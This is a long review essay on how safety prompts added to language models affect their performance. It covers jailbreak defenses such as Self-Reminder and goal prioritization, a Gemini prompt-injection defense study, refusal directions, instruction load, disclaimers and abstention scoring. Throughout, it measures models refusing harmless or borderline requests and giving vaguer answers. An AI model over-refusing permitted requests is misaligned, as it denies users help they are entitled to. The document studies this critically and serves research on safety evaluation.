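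*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023), the original test of goal prioritization, found an acceptable effect on harmless requests, at least for larger models. It counted how often each model's answers to 180 harmless queries beat those of an older model, text-davinci-003. General performance was similar to that under Self-Reminder. But if 20% of 180 queries change outcome between prompts, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the difference is about 9 percentage points or more. This kind of score can also miss a loss, because an answer can become noticeably worse and still beat the older model's.

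The later paper *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested refusal examples on two 7B models and found that they sharply lowered the scores of one but not the other. Llama 2's MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 3.96, a loss of 38%. Vicuna's went from 6.70 to 6.81, a change no larger than the variation between single runs that Jiang and colleagues observed. In a separate test with 800 instructions, Llama 2's average rating fell from 4.45 to 3.95 out of 5, while Vicuna's rose slightly.

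Xu and colleagues suggest that oversensitivity explains losses of this kind on Llama 2. That fits the XSTest results, in which Llama 2 refused many safe questions even without a safety prompt. The refusal examples reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama 2 from 32% to zero, but the same attack still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna, whose performance the examples did not reduce.

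The position of the examples can matter as well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied a related threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email that the model reads. Google's researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash examples of how to ignore such instructions. The examples reduced successful attacks by 10% when they were in the system prompt and by 40% to 80% when they came after the email. However, placing them there also lowered the quality of harmless answers.

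### Large losses in a 2026 comparison

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, reports much larger performance losses on ordinary tasks than the Mistral results would suggest. It tested 11 defenses on six small open-weight models. The tests included GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school math problems; IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions about form; and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The table shows the loss in utility, in percentage points, for three of the models. Negative numbers mean that the score rose.

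| Model | Added prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU-Pro health | MMLU-Pro law | MMLU-Pro math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-Reminder | 32.9 | −0.7 | 38.3 | 22.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goal prioritization | 73.2 | 26.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Self-Reminder | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal examples | 1.3 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
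| Mistral 7B | Goal prioritization | 7.2 | 13.7 | 26.3 | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Self-Reminder | 5.2 | −2.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Refusal examples | 1.7 | −2.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | Goal prioritization | 77.8 | 9.2 | 41.6 | 22.3 | 44.9 |

Refusals probably explain little of the largest losses. With the goal prioritization prompt, Qwen2 solved 2% of the school math problems, down from 80%. But it fully refused just 1.2% of ordinary questions from real users with the same prompt, compared with 1.6% without it, so it is unlikely to have refused nearly all the math problems.

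The MMLU-Pro scores suggest another explanation, which is that the grading program often failed to extract an answer from the models' responses. With goal prioritization, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 scored between 7% and 11% in all three subjects. Guessing would get about 10%, since most of the questions have ten options. A model that reasons poorly but still picks an option should usually do better than that.

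The results for LlamaGuard, another defense in the comparison, support this reading. LlamaGuard is a separate filter that checks answers after the model has written them, so it can block an answer but can't make the model reason worse. It reduced the law scores of all three models to 9% or 10%, the same level as goal prioritization did for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. Missing answers can therefore produce these scores. The added prompts probably lowered scores by changing the form of the answer, but someone would have to read the answers to confirm this.

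A change of format would still hurt a developer whose software parses the model's answers, though a person reading them might not notice any loss. The large numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence that safety instructions make models worse at math or law.

If 20% of GSM8K answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.2 points. On that assumption, Self-Reminder's 5.2-point drop for Qwen2 is well above chance variation, but its 1.0-point drop for Mistral 7B is not. Refusal examples lower GSM8K accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in three results, none of them clearly different from zero.

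Zhang and colleagues also measured refusals directly and found that, on ordinary questions from users, Self-Reminder changed the rate of full refusals by less than 2 points for all five models they tried it on, up for some and down for others. The changes on XSTest's safe questions were larger but also mixed, from a fall of 5.6 points for Qwen2 to a rise of 6.9 points for Llama 3.1. The reminder did little to improve safety on plain questions. Three of the five models answered slightly more of XSTest's unsafe questions with it than without it.

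### Ordinary tasks and borderline requests in the same experiment

The contrast between ordinary tasks and borderline requests is clearest when researchers test both under the same prompts, as Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) did with three diffusion language models in *Beyond the Prompt*. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over many rounds, several at a time.

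Hazimeh and colleagues took 180 questions from each of four tests: ARC-Challenge for school science, MATH-500 for mathematics, MBPP for short Python programs, and the safe questions in XSTest. A classifier labeled whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the percentage of refusals, and its third column is the average for ARC-Challenge, MATH-500 and MBPP.

| Model | Added prompt | Science, math and coding | XSTest safe questions |
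|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| LLaDA-8B | Self-Reminder | 0.9 | 20.6 |
| LLaDA-8B | RPO | 0.2 | 28.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | None | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Self-Reminder | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | RPO | 0.7 | 28.3 |
| Dream-7B | None | 1.1 | 28.3 |
| Dream-7B | Self-Reminder | 2.6 | 27.5 |
| Dream-7B | RPO | 5.6 | 58.0 |

On LLaDA-8B, Self-Reminder and RPO kept refusals under 1% on ordinary science, math and coding tests but raised them by 8.3 and 16.1 points on XSTest. Testing only on the ordinary tasks would therefore have missed most of the increase in refusals.

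The evidence is stronger for RPO than for Self-Reminder. RPO raised LLaDA-8B's refusals on XSTest from 22 questions to 51. Even if the model refused entirely different questions under the two prompts, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Self-Reminder raised refusals from 22 to 37. In the same worst case, that difference would occur by chance about 7% of the time, but the probability would be much lower if most of the 22 original refusals recurred, as seems likely. LLaDA 1.5 gave similar results, but it is LLaDA-8B with further training, so it isn't a fully independent check.

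Dream-7B is an exception to this pattern. With Self-Reminder, it refused about as many XSTest prompts as before and slightly more ordinary tasks, mostly in math. RPO doubled its refusals on XSTest and led it to refuse 11.7% of the coding problems. A safety prompt can therefore make a model refuse requests unrelated to safety, at least when the prompt, like RPO's, is a string of symbols that no person would write.

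The experiment measured refusals, not whether answers were correct, so it could not detect worse performance on ordinary tasks. Hazimeh and colleagues also excluded garbled answers, and doing so could hide another kind of failure.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which is mainly about a reminder that adapts to the request, also compares refusals with and without Self-Reminder. On a set of general harmless requests, the model refused none without a reminder and 0.13% with Self-Reminder. On a set of harmless requests that the model had refused before, it refused 88.7% without a reminder and 83.6% with Self-Reminder.

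The second pair of numbers is a poor test of how Self-Reminder affects over-refusal, despite the apparent reduction, because the set contains only requests that the model had already refused. Refusals had almost no room to rise, so a reminder that caused the model to refuse many new borderline requests would look harmless here. The result for general requests doesn't have this problem. In both that result and the LLaDA results, Self-Reminder caused very few refusals on ordinary requests.

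### Do the small losses on ordinary tasks exceed noise?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a safety prompt more opportunity to affect the result. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, tested a long safety prompt on two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models. The prompt has five safety rules, covering illegal or unethical activity, dangerous weapons, copyright, privacy, and sexual or violent content. It also has five general rules that ask for informative, helpful and balanced answers, which Wu and colleagues added because they had noticed that safety rules alone made the models overcautious. The model must then check its proposed answer against the rules, cite the relevant ones and decide whether to refuse.

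The table compares accuracy on four ordinary tests and refusal rates on two sets of borderline requests, all in percent. ARC-Challenge and GSM8K are described above, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of general knowledge questions.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, no prompt | With safety prompt | Qwen3-14B, no prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 94.6 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
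| MATH, correct | 94.0 | 91.4 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| MMLU-Redux, correct | 83.1 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 92.4 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Average of the four | 91.0 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| XSTest, refused | 10.4 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| OKTest, refused | 15.3 | 13.3 | 7.7 | 15.7 |

The share of safe responses to six kinds of jailbreak rose from about 21% to about 84% for both models. Average scores on ordinary tests fell by 0.77 points for the DeepSeek model and 0.24 points for Qwen3.

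Neither average is clearly more than noise. Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose in two, and eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The largest loss was 2.6 points on MATH for the DeepSeek model, or 13 of 500 problems. If 8% of the problems changed outcome between prompts, that loss is about two standard errors, and one result of that size among eight comparisons is not unusual. Wu and colleagues ran these tests at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with the same prompt.

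Determining whether losses this small are real would take a large experiment. If 5% of questions change outcome between the two prompts, detecting a true loss of 0.77 points with 80% power takes about 6,600 questions, and detecting a loss of 0.24 points takes about 68,000. The experiment would also need a placebo clause, since Romanou and colleagues saw larger drops after adding text unrelated to safety.

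The effect on borderline requests depends on the model. For Qwen3, the prompt raised refusals on XSTest from 11 questions to 35, which is too large an increase to be chance even if the model refused entirely different questions with and without the prompt. Refusals doubled on OKTest, another set of safe questions with alarming words. For the DeepSeek model, refusals rose by five on XSTest and fell on OKTest, so the average over the two sets stayed the same. The XSTest increase is too small to establish an effect, however many questions the model refused both with and without the prompt.

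Mistral 7B's loss on MT-Bench is evidence that safety prompts can hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The loss was several times the variation between runs, and MT-Bench consists of everyday chat requests. This result may differ from those of the other tests because newer models handle safety prompts better, or because the tests measure different things. A math problem has one correct answer, and a model that adds warnings or writes in a more guarded tone can still get it right. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the whole reply, so the same warnings and tone could lower the score. The tests by Wu and colleagues and Hazimeh and colleagues would miss that kind of loss, so they don't show that open-ended answers stay as good.

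A modest share of borderline requests can account for most of the total performance loss. Qwen3 lost 0.24 points on ordinary tasks and 9.6 points on requests like those in XSTest. If these figures are accurate and 2% of a product's traffic is borderline, the overall loss is about 0.43 points, nearly half of it from borderline requests. If 10% is borderline, the loss rises to about 1.2 points, more than four-fifths of it from borderline requests. Their true share of the loss may be smaller, because real borderline requests are probably less extreme than XSTest's, which Röttger and colleagues wrote specifically to provoke mistaken refusals.

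## Why would a clause that does not apply to the task change the result?

A clause about weapons or crime is irrelevant to a school math problem, so a lower score on such problems needs an explanation. There are four main candidates: the clause may make the model more likely to refuse requests of every kind, following instructions may interfere with solving the task, each new instruction may make the others harder to follow, or extra text of any kind may lower performance.

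### A general shift towards refusal

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, which describe a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find a "refusal direction" in this space, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result points from answering towards refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing this direction from a model's activations largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

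A safety prompt could work by helping the model recognize harm or by shifting its activations in this direction for every request. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, using eight open-weight models with 7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They recorded each model's activations with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, including the default prompts for Llama 2 and Mistral.

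The harmful and harmless questions already formed separate groups without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually partly towards refusal, and did not noticeably separate them further. The table shows the effect of Llama 2's default prompt on six of the models. It gives the percentage of 100 new harmless questions that each model refused, and the percentage of 100 ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

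| Model | Refusals, no prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Wins, no prompt | Wins, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 19 | 66 | 47 |
| Code Llama | 3 | 22 | 54 | 52 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 68 | 65 |
| Orca 2 | 1 | 5 | 63 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 2 | 56 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0 | 4 | 79 | 77 |

Refusals rose for all six models, but only Llama 2 clearly did worse on ordinary instructions. Its score fell 19 points, a drop that would occur by chance only about 5% of the time even if its outcomes under the two prompts overlapped as little as possible. Code Llama's refusals rose just as much, but its score fell only 2 points, well within chance, so a shift towards refusal doesn't always lower performance on ordinary tasks.

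Later behavioral experiments show the same pattern. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sentence safety prompt that asks Gemma 3 1B to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. *PsychoSafe* also reports refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. The table applies the signal detection formulas to both sets of results. A higher d′ means better discrimination between safe and unsafe requests, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse.

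| Safety prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PsychoSafe* | 59.0% → 78.5% | 13.2% → 24.0% | 1.34 → 1.50 | 0.44 → −0.04 |
| Dherin and colleagues | 73.5% → 86.2% | 11.6% → 19.6% | 1.82 → 1.95 | 0.28 → −0.12 |

In both cases d′ rose slightly, possibly by chance, while c fell much more. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's comparison of 13 models, the average c was 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first. At the average d′ of about 2.4, that drop in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

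A general shift also explains why borderline requests are affected most. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that the activations for wrongly refused requests overlap with those for harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to training, where models learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of harmful requests, such as a plea for help. The closer a harmless request is to one of these triggers, the more likely the model is to refuse it.

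Suppose a clause multiplies the odds of refusal by four for every request. If the model refused a borderline request 10% of the time without the clause, it would refuse it about 31% of the time with the clause. The refusal rate on an ordinary task might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, which no benchmark would detect. The factor of four is realistic, since the safety prompt that Wu and colleagues tested on Qwen3 multiplied the odds of refusal on XSTest by about 3.5.

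The first of the theory's two weaknesses is that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The direction for wrongful refusals varied by task, and on average it only partly matched the direction for refusals of harmful requests. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, leveled off at about 0.4. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced proper refusals more than wrongful ones. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pushing a model along any of several distinct refusal directions produced much the same trade-off between proper and wrongful refusals. The differences between directions may therefore have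 little effect on how much performance is lost.

In principle, a safety prompt doesn't have to move all requests the same way. Zheng and colleagues trained a prompt made of numbers rather than words to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Compared with Llama 2's default prompt, it reduced average refusals of harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0% and also made the models safer. Dherin and colleagues likewise reduced both wrongful refusals and harmful answers by about 4 percentage points each, but wrongful refusals were still about 15.5%, compared with 11.6% with no safety instruction. People can't write these trained prompts by hand.

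### Interference between following instructions and solving the task

A shift towards refusal can't explain why a model attempts a task and gets it wrong. Qi and colleagues looked for such failures by adding instructions that should have made no difference, because the model's own correct answer already satisfied them.

The researchers began with 1,000 math problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and 319 coding tasks. For each of 21 models, they kept only the tasks it solved without added constraints. They derived five constraints from each correct answer, covering its length, keywords, method, style and structure. Programs extracted the length and keywords, and a language model described the other three. For example, if a correct answer had 20 sentences and never used the word "metal", the constraints might require at least 18 sentences and forbid that word. In a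 manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the answers they came from.

Finally, the researchers added the five constraints to the original task in random order and ran the model again. The resulting SustainScore is

SustainScore = tasks solved with the constraints ÷ tasks solved without them

where the top number counts only tasks that the model had also solved without constraints. A score of 100% means that it solved all of them again. The table gives results for six models.

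| Model | Math | Multi-fact questions | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9 | 78.9 | 61.2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Some failures were errors of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people owned, while avoiding the word "metal" and writing at least 18 sentences. It correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. Other failures were errors of form. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a correct test for whether two intervals overlap, but it also had to use the word "close" in a function or variable name. It put the word in the function's name, which the task had fixed, so the answer counted as a failure.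 Failures like this may account for many of the losses in coding, where keyword constraints lowered performance more than any other type.

The scores overstate the harm because of how the researchers selected the tasks. They report no rerun of the original tasks without constraints, but a rerun would be a weak control because all the models ran at temperature 0 and would mostly repeat their first answers. Their test with lengthened math questions is a better control. The six models tested lost an average of 5.4 points with the longer questions and 10.6 points with the constraints. All six did worse with the constraints, so the remaining 5 points, about half of the loss in math, are probably a real effect. There was no such control for the other two subjects, which had the largest losses.

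Qi and colleagues suggest that the constraints draw too much of the model's attention. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the next one. The researchers found the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention and measured whether constraint tokens were overrepresented in it. In seven models working on math problems, constraint tokens were more overrepresented during failed answers than during successful ones, especially near the end. This is only a correlation, and a model that has already made a mistake might give the constraints more attention as a result. The researchers did not test whether reducing attention to the constraints prevented failures. Telling the models to put the correct solution first gave no consistent improvement.

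The results may not carry over to safety clauses. Every constraint in the experiment applied to the answer, so the model had to take it into account while writing. A refusal condition does not apply when a model is solving a math problem. A required disclaimer or a confirm-before-acting rule is more like the constraints Qi and colleagues tested, because it can apply to harmless tasks too.

### The number of instructions in the prompt

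In system prompts like those that Patsakis and colleagues collected, a safety clause is one of many instructions. If a model can follow only a limited number of instructions at once, adding the clause could cause it to fail to follow another.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how quickly this happens. She asked 15 models to write short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked each constraint. If k is the number of constraints, the average chance of satisfying any one of them was about

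72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint lowered a model's chance of satisfying any given constraint by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of satisfying every constraint once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Each addition lowered Claude 4.7 Opus's success rate on a single constraint by about 2% of its previous value and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by about 28%.

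*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions, mostly about the form and content of an answer. This table shows the percentage of instructions that three models followed when giving advice.

| Number of instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 5 | 83 | 82 | 85 |
| 16 | 62 | 54 | 26 |
| 20 | 60 | 43 | 20 |

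The two studies disagree about why compliance falls as instructions are added. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so compliance falls mainly because each added instruction is another chance to fail. Anand and Chattaraj found that particular instructions conflict. Requiring JSON output, for instance, made it impossible to follow nine other instructions, such as those that called for headings. The studies probably disagree largely because Vasileva removed incompatible combinations of instructions and Anand and Chattaraj did not. If conflicts matter most, how much a safety clause hurts performance depends on what else is in the prompt. A required disclaimer, for example, could break a rule that the answer contain only JSON.

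Both studies show that the models followed fewer instructions, but neither shows that they solved fewer problems. Accuracy can fall even when compliance stays high. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in answers to math problems, models satisfied over 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. A model can also ignore a word limit and still get the right answer. A heavy load of instructions lowers a task score directly only if the neglected instruction affects grading, such as one that sets the format of the final answer.

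These studies probably overstate the load from a refusal condition, since all their instructions applied to every answer. Vasileva found that adding constraints most hurt a model's ability to follow the ones it has to track while it writes, such as the number of sentences, and hardly affected simple yes-or-no choices. Checking once whether a request is about weapons seems closer to a yes-or-no choice.

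### Longer prompts

The simplest explanation is that any extra text makes the task harder. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on math, question answering and coding with inputs of increasing length. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% even when the models could find all the relevant information. But these losses came with long inputs, and a typical safety clause adds only a few dozen tokens.

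A comparison of prompt lengths closer to this scale found no harm. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) repeated a system prompt for Qwen3-4B, which increased the average input from 228 to 452 tokens. The model's score on a test of tool use went from 22.9 to 23.6, a change smaller than the variation between runs. With a prompt of about the same length that contained useful new instructions, the model scored 37.5, so the content mattered far more than the length.

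Extra tokens can even help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and the model's answer. The filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, perhaps by giving the model more steps in which to compute. Filler placed before the question, where a system prompt goes, didn't help.

Irrelevant text can bias a model's answers. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated text to questions about images. Accuracy generally fell, and in most settings the models answered "yes" less often. The changes were usually larger when the prompt suggested the text might be related to the image. A safety clause presented as relevant to every request could have a similar effect, although no one has shown this for text-only tasks.

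In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment with 20 instructions, padding also reduced the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed from 63% to 49%, while the two weaker models' results barely changed. But reordering the instructions without padding reduced Sonnet's share to 50%, so the change in wording or order may matter more than the length.

The review *Prompt Governance?* (2026) lists slower responses and higher costs among the drawbacks of long prompts. But the total time can fall if the prompt makes answers shorter. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) compared eight answers with a fixed system prompt and eight without it for each of 500 requests, and the answers with the prompt were typically shorter.

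### Experiments that would separate the causes

The explanations predict different results when researchers replace the safety clause with other text of the same length. One replacement is a placebo clause, which contains no instruction. Another is an instruction that is unrelated to safety and never applies to the test, such as "If the user asks for a train time, use the 24-hour clock."

| Cause | Form the loss takes | Effect of a placebo clause | Effect of an unrelated instruction |
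|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards refusal | Refusals, mostly of borderline requests | None | None |
| Interference | Wrong answers to tasks of any kind | None | Similar to the safety clause |
| Instruction load | Other instructions neglected, especially in prompts that already have many | None | Similar to the safety clause |
| Longer prompt | Worse results on tasks of any kind | Similar to the safety clause | Similar to the safety clause |

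An experiment should therefore run all these versions on both ordinary tasks and borderline requests. To distinguish interference from instruction load, it should also grade the answer and its format separately, and repeat the test in short and long system prompts. If the model follows every instruction but gets more answers wrong, interference is the better explanation. If the answers are right but break the required format, mainly in the long prompt, the number of instructions is more likely the cause.

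Researchers can also test the refusal shift in open-weight models by leaving the clause in the prompt and removing the refusal direction from the activations. If harmless requests then succeed as often as they did without the clause, the shift probably caused the loss. A partial recovery would be harder to interpret, because Maskey and colleagues found that wrongful refusals lie only partly along that direction.

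## Do cautionary instructions make answers longer, vaguer or slower?

Even when a model with a safety clause in its prompt answers a harmless request, it may add warnings, leave out details or take longer to reply. The table shows four kinds of cautious wording, using invented replies to the question "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?"

| Kind of wording | Example | Cost to the reader |
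|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Probably three or four days." | None if the model is unsure; otherwise a good answer sounds doubtful |
| Disclaimer | "I am an AI, not a food safety expert. Three or four days." | A longer answer with the same content |
| Unneeded referral | "Three or four days, but ask a doctor before you eat it." | A pointless errand |
| Non-substantive answer | "It's good that you are careful. Many things affect how long food keeps." | The question remains open |

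Answers that lack substance are the hardest to count because they contain no refusal. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless request that gets a proper answer when worded neutrally but only reassurance when the user adds an emotional statement. The experiment changed the user's wording, so it doesn't show whether a safety clause has the same effect.

### Warnings that come from training

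Models add some warnings without being told to, so a cautionary instruction is responsible only for the additional ones. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 common medical questions to models from several years, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, and in an average of 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The decline was uneven. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

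The amount of caution also depends on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models with no system prompt. They wrote each case as a clinician, a relative and the patient might describe it. Many models replied to clinicians as a consulting colleague would, but gave patients and relatives hedged, simplified advice.

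According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), earlier research found that models rarely hedge, or soften a statement with words such as "possibly", because they tend to favor decisiveness. The hedges they do use are a weak guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. Discarding every hedged answer would therefore remove many correct answers and leave most of the errors.

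No published experiment appears to have varied only a disclaimer or hedging clause in the prompt and compared the length, directness, accuracy and user ratings of the answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) comes close, using pairs of prompts that differ mainly in a sentence asking the model to hedge when uncertain. But in its multiple-choice version, the plain prompt also asks for only the answer letter, so a difference in length would partly reflect that request.

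A 30-token disclaimer makes a 300-token explanation 10% longer but doubles the length of a 30-token answer. A clause that requires a disclaimer on every reply therefore lengthens replies most, proportionally, in products that give short answers.

### How readers respond to disclaimers

Readers seem to pay little attention to disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people read short passages of advice with disclaimers in different positions. They generally rated the passages as credible, and moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no statistically significant difference. The subject mattered more, as they trusted medical and wellness advice more than financial advice. However, *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In some, disclaimers made users more cautious, while in others, experienced users ignored them.

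These studies are about trust and don't establish whether a disclaimer makes an answer less useful or more tiresome to read, which is what matters here. If readers mostly skip the disclaimer, it probably does little harm or good.

### Measuring what a vague answer leaves out

One way to measure vagueness is to list the information a good answer would contain and count how much of it the model provides. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues did this in *Useless but Safe?* (2026) for 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity online for a marketing course. Each request had a checklist of about 18 harmless pieces of information, and a language model judged each item separately.

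The first replies of 14 models covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the user stated the harmless purpose at the start, coverage rose to 25.1% to 72.1%, with GPT-5.4 going from 31.4% to 63.2%. The models could provide much of the missing information but left it out because the user's purpose was unclear.

This experiment varied the user's explanation, not the system prompt, so it doesn't measure how a safety clause affects performance. But researchers could use the same checklists to score replies with and without a safety clause, which would show whether the model still answers but says less. They would also need to measure length, because a longer reply has more chances to cover an item.

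### Instructions to say "I don't know"

An abstention instruction tells the model to leave a question unanswered when it is unsure. One wording in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) is "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN". Such an instruction prevents some wrong answers and some right ones, so whether it lowers measured performance depends on how the test scores a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an unanswered question earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

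p − L(1 − p)

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

Without a cautionary instruction, a model might answer all 100 questions on a test and get 60 right. With the instruction, it might leave 35 unanswered, of which it would have gotten 8 right and 27 wrong.

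| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| With the instruction | 52 | 13 | 35 | 52 | 39 | 13 |

The instruction loses 8 right answers and avoids 27 wrong ones. The score therefore falls by 8 points on a test that counts only right answers, but rises by 19 on a test that also deducts a point for each wrong one. The break-even penalty is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided, which is 8/27, or about 0.3. If a right answer is worth 1 point, the instruction is worth having when a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 points of harm.

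Most major tests have no penalty for wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reviewed ten influential ones and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. It also tested GPT-5-mini on 4,326 factual questions, with and without an instruction always to give its best guess. Without the instruction, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction added 5.8 points of accuracy and almost 56 points of errors, so if a right answer earns one point, guessing would score worse once each wrong answer lost more than about 0.1 points.

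Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested the opposite instruction on questions about obscure facts, telling models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The percentages below are calculated from the share of questions each model answered and its error rate on those answers.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 45 | 52 | −6 |
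| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 56 | 44 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" if uncertain | 48 | 23 | 25 |

The instruction raises GPT-5 mini's score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.5 points, and Gemini's only if it is more than about 0.37. A third model, Llama 3 8B, answered only 0.2% of the questions under the instruction, too few to be useful at any realistic penalty.

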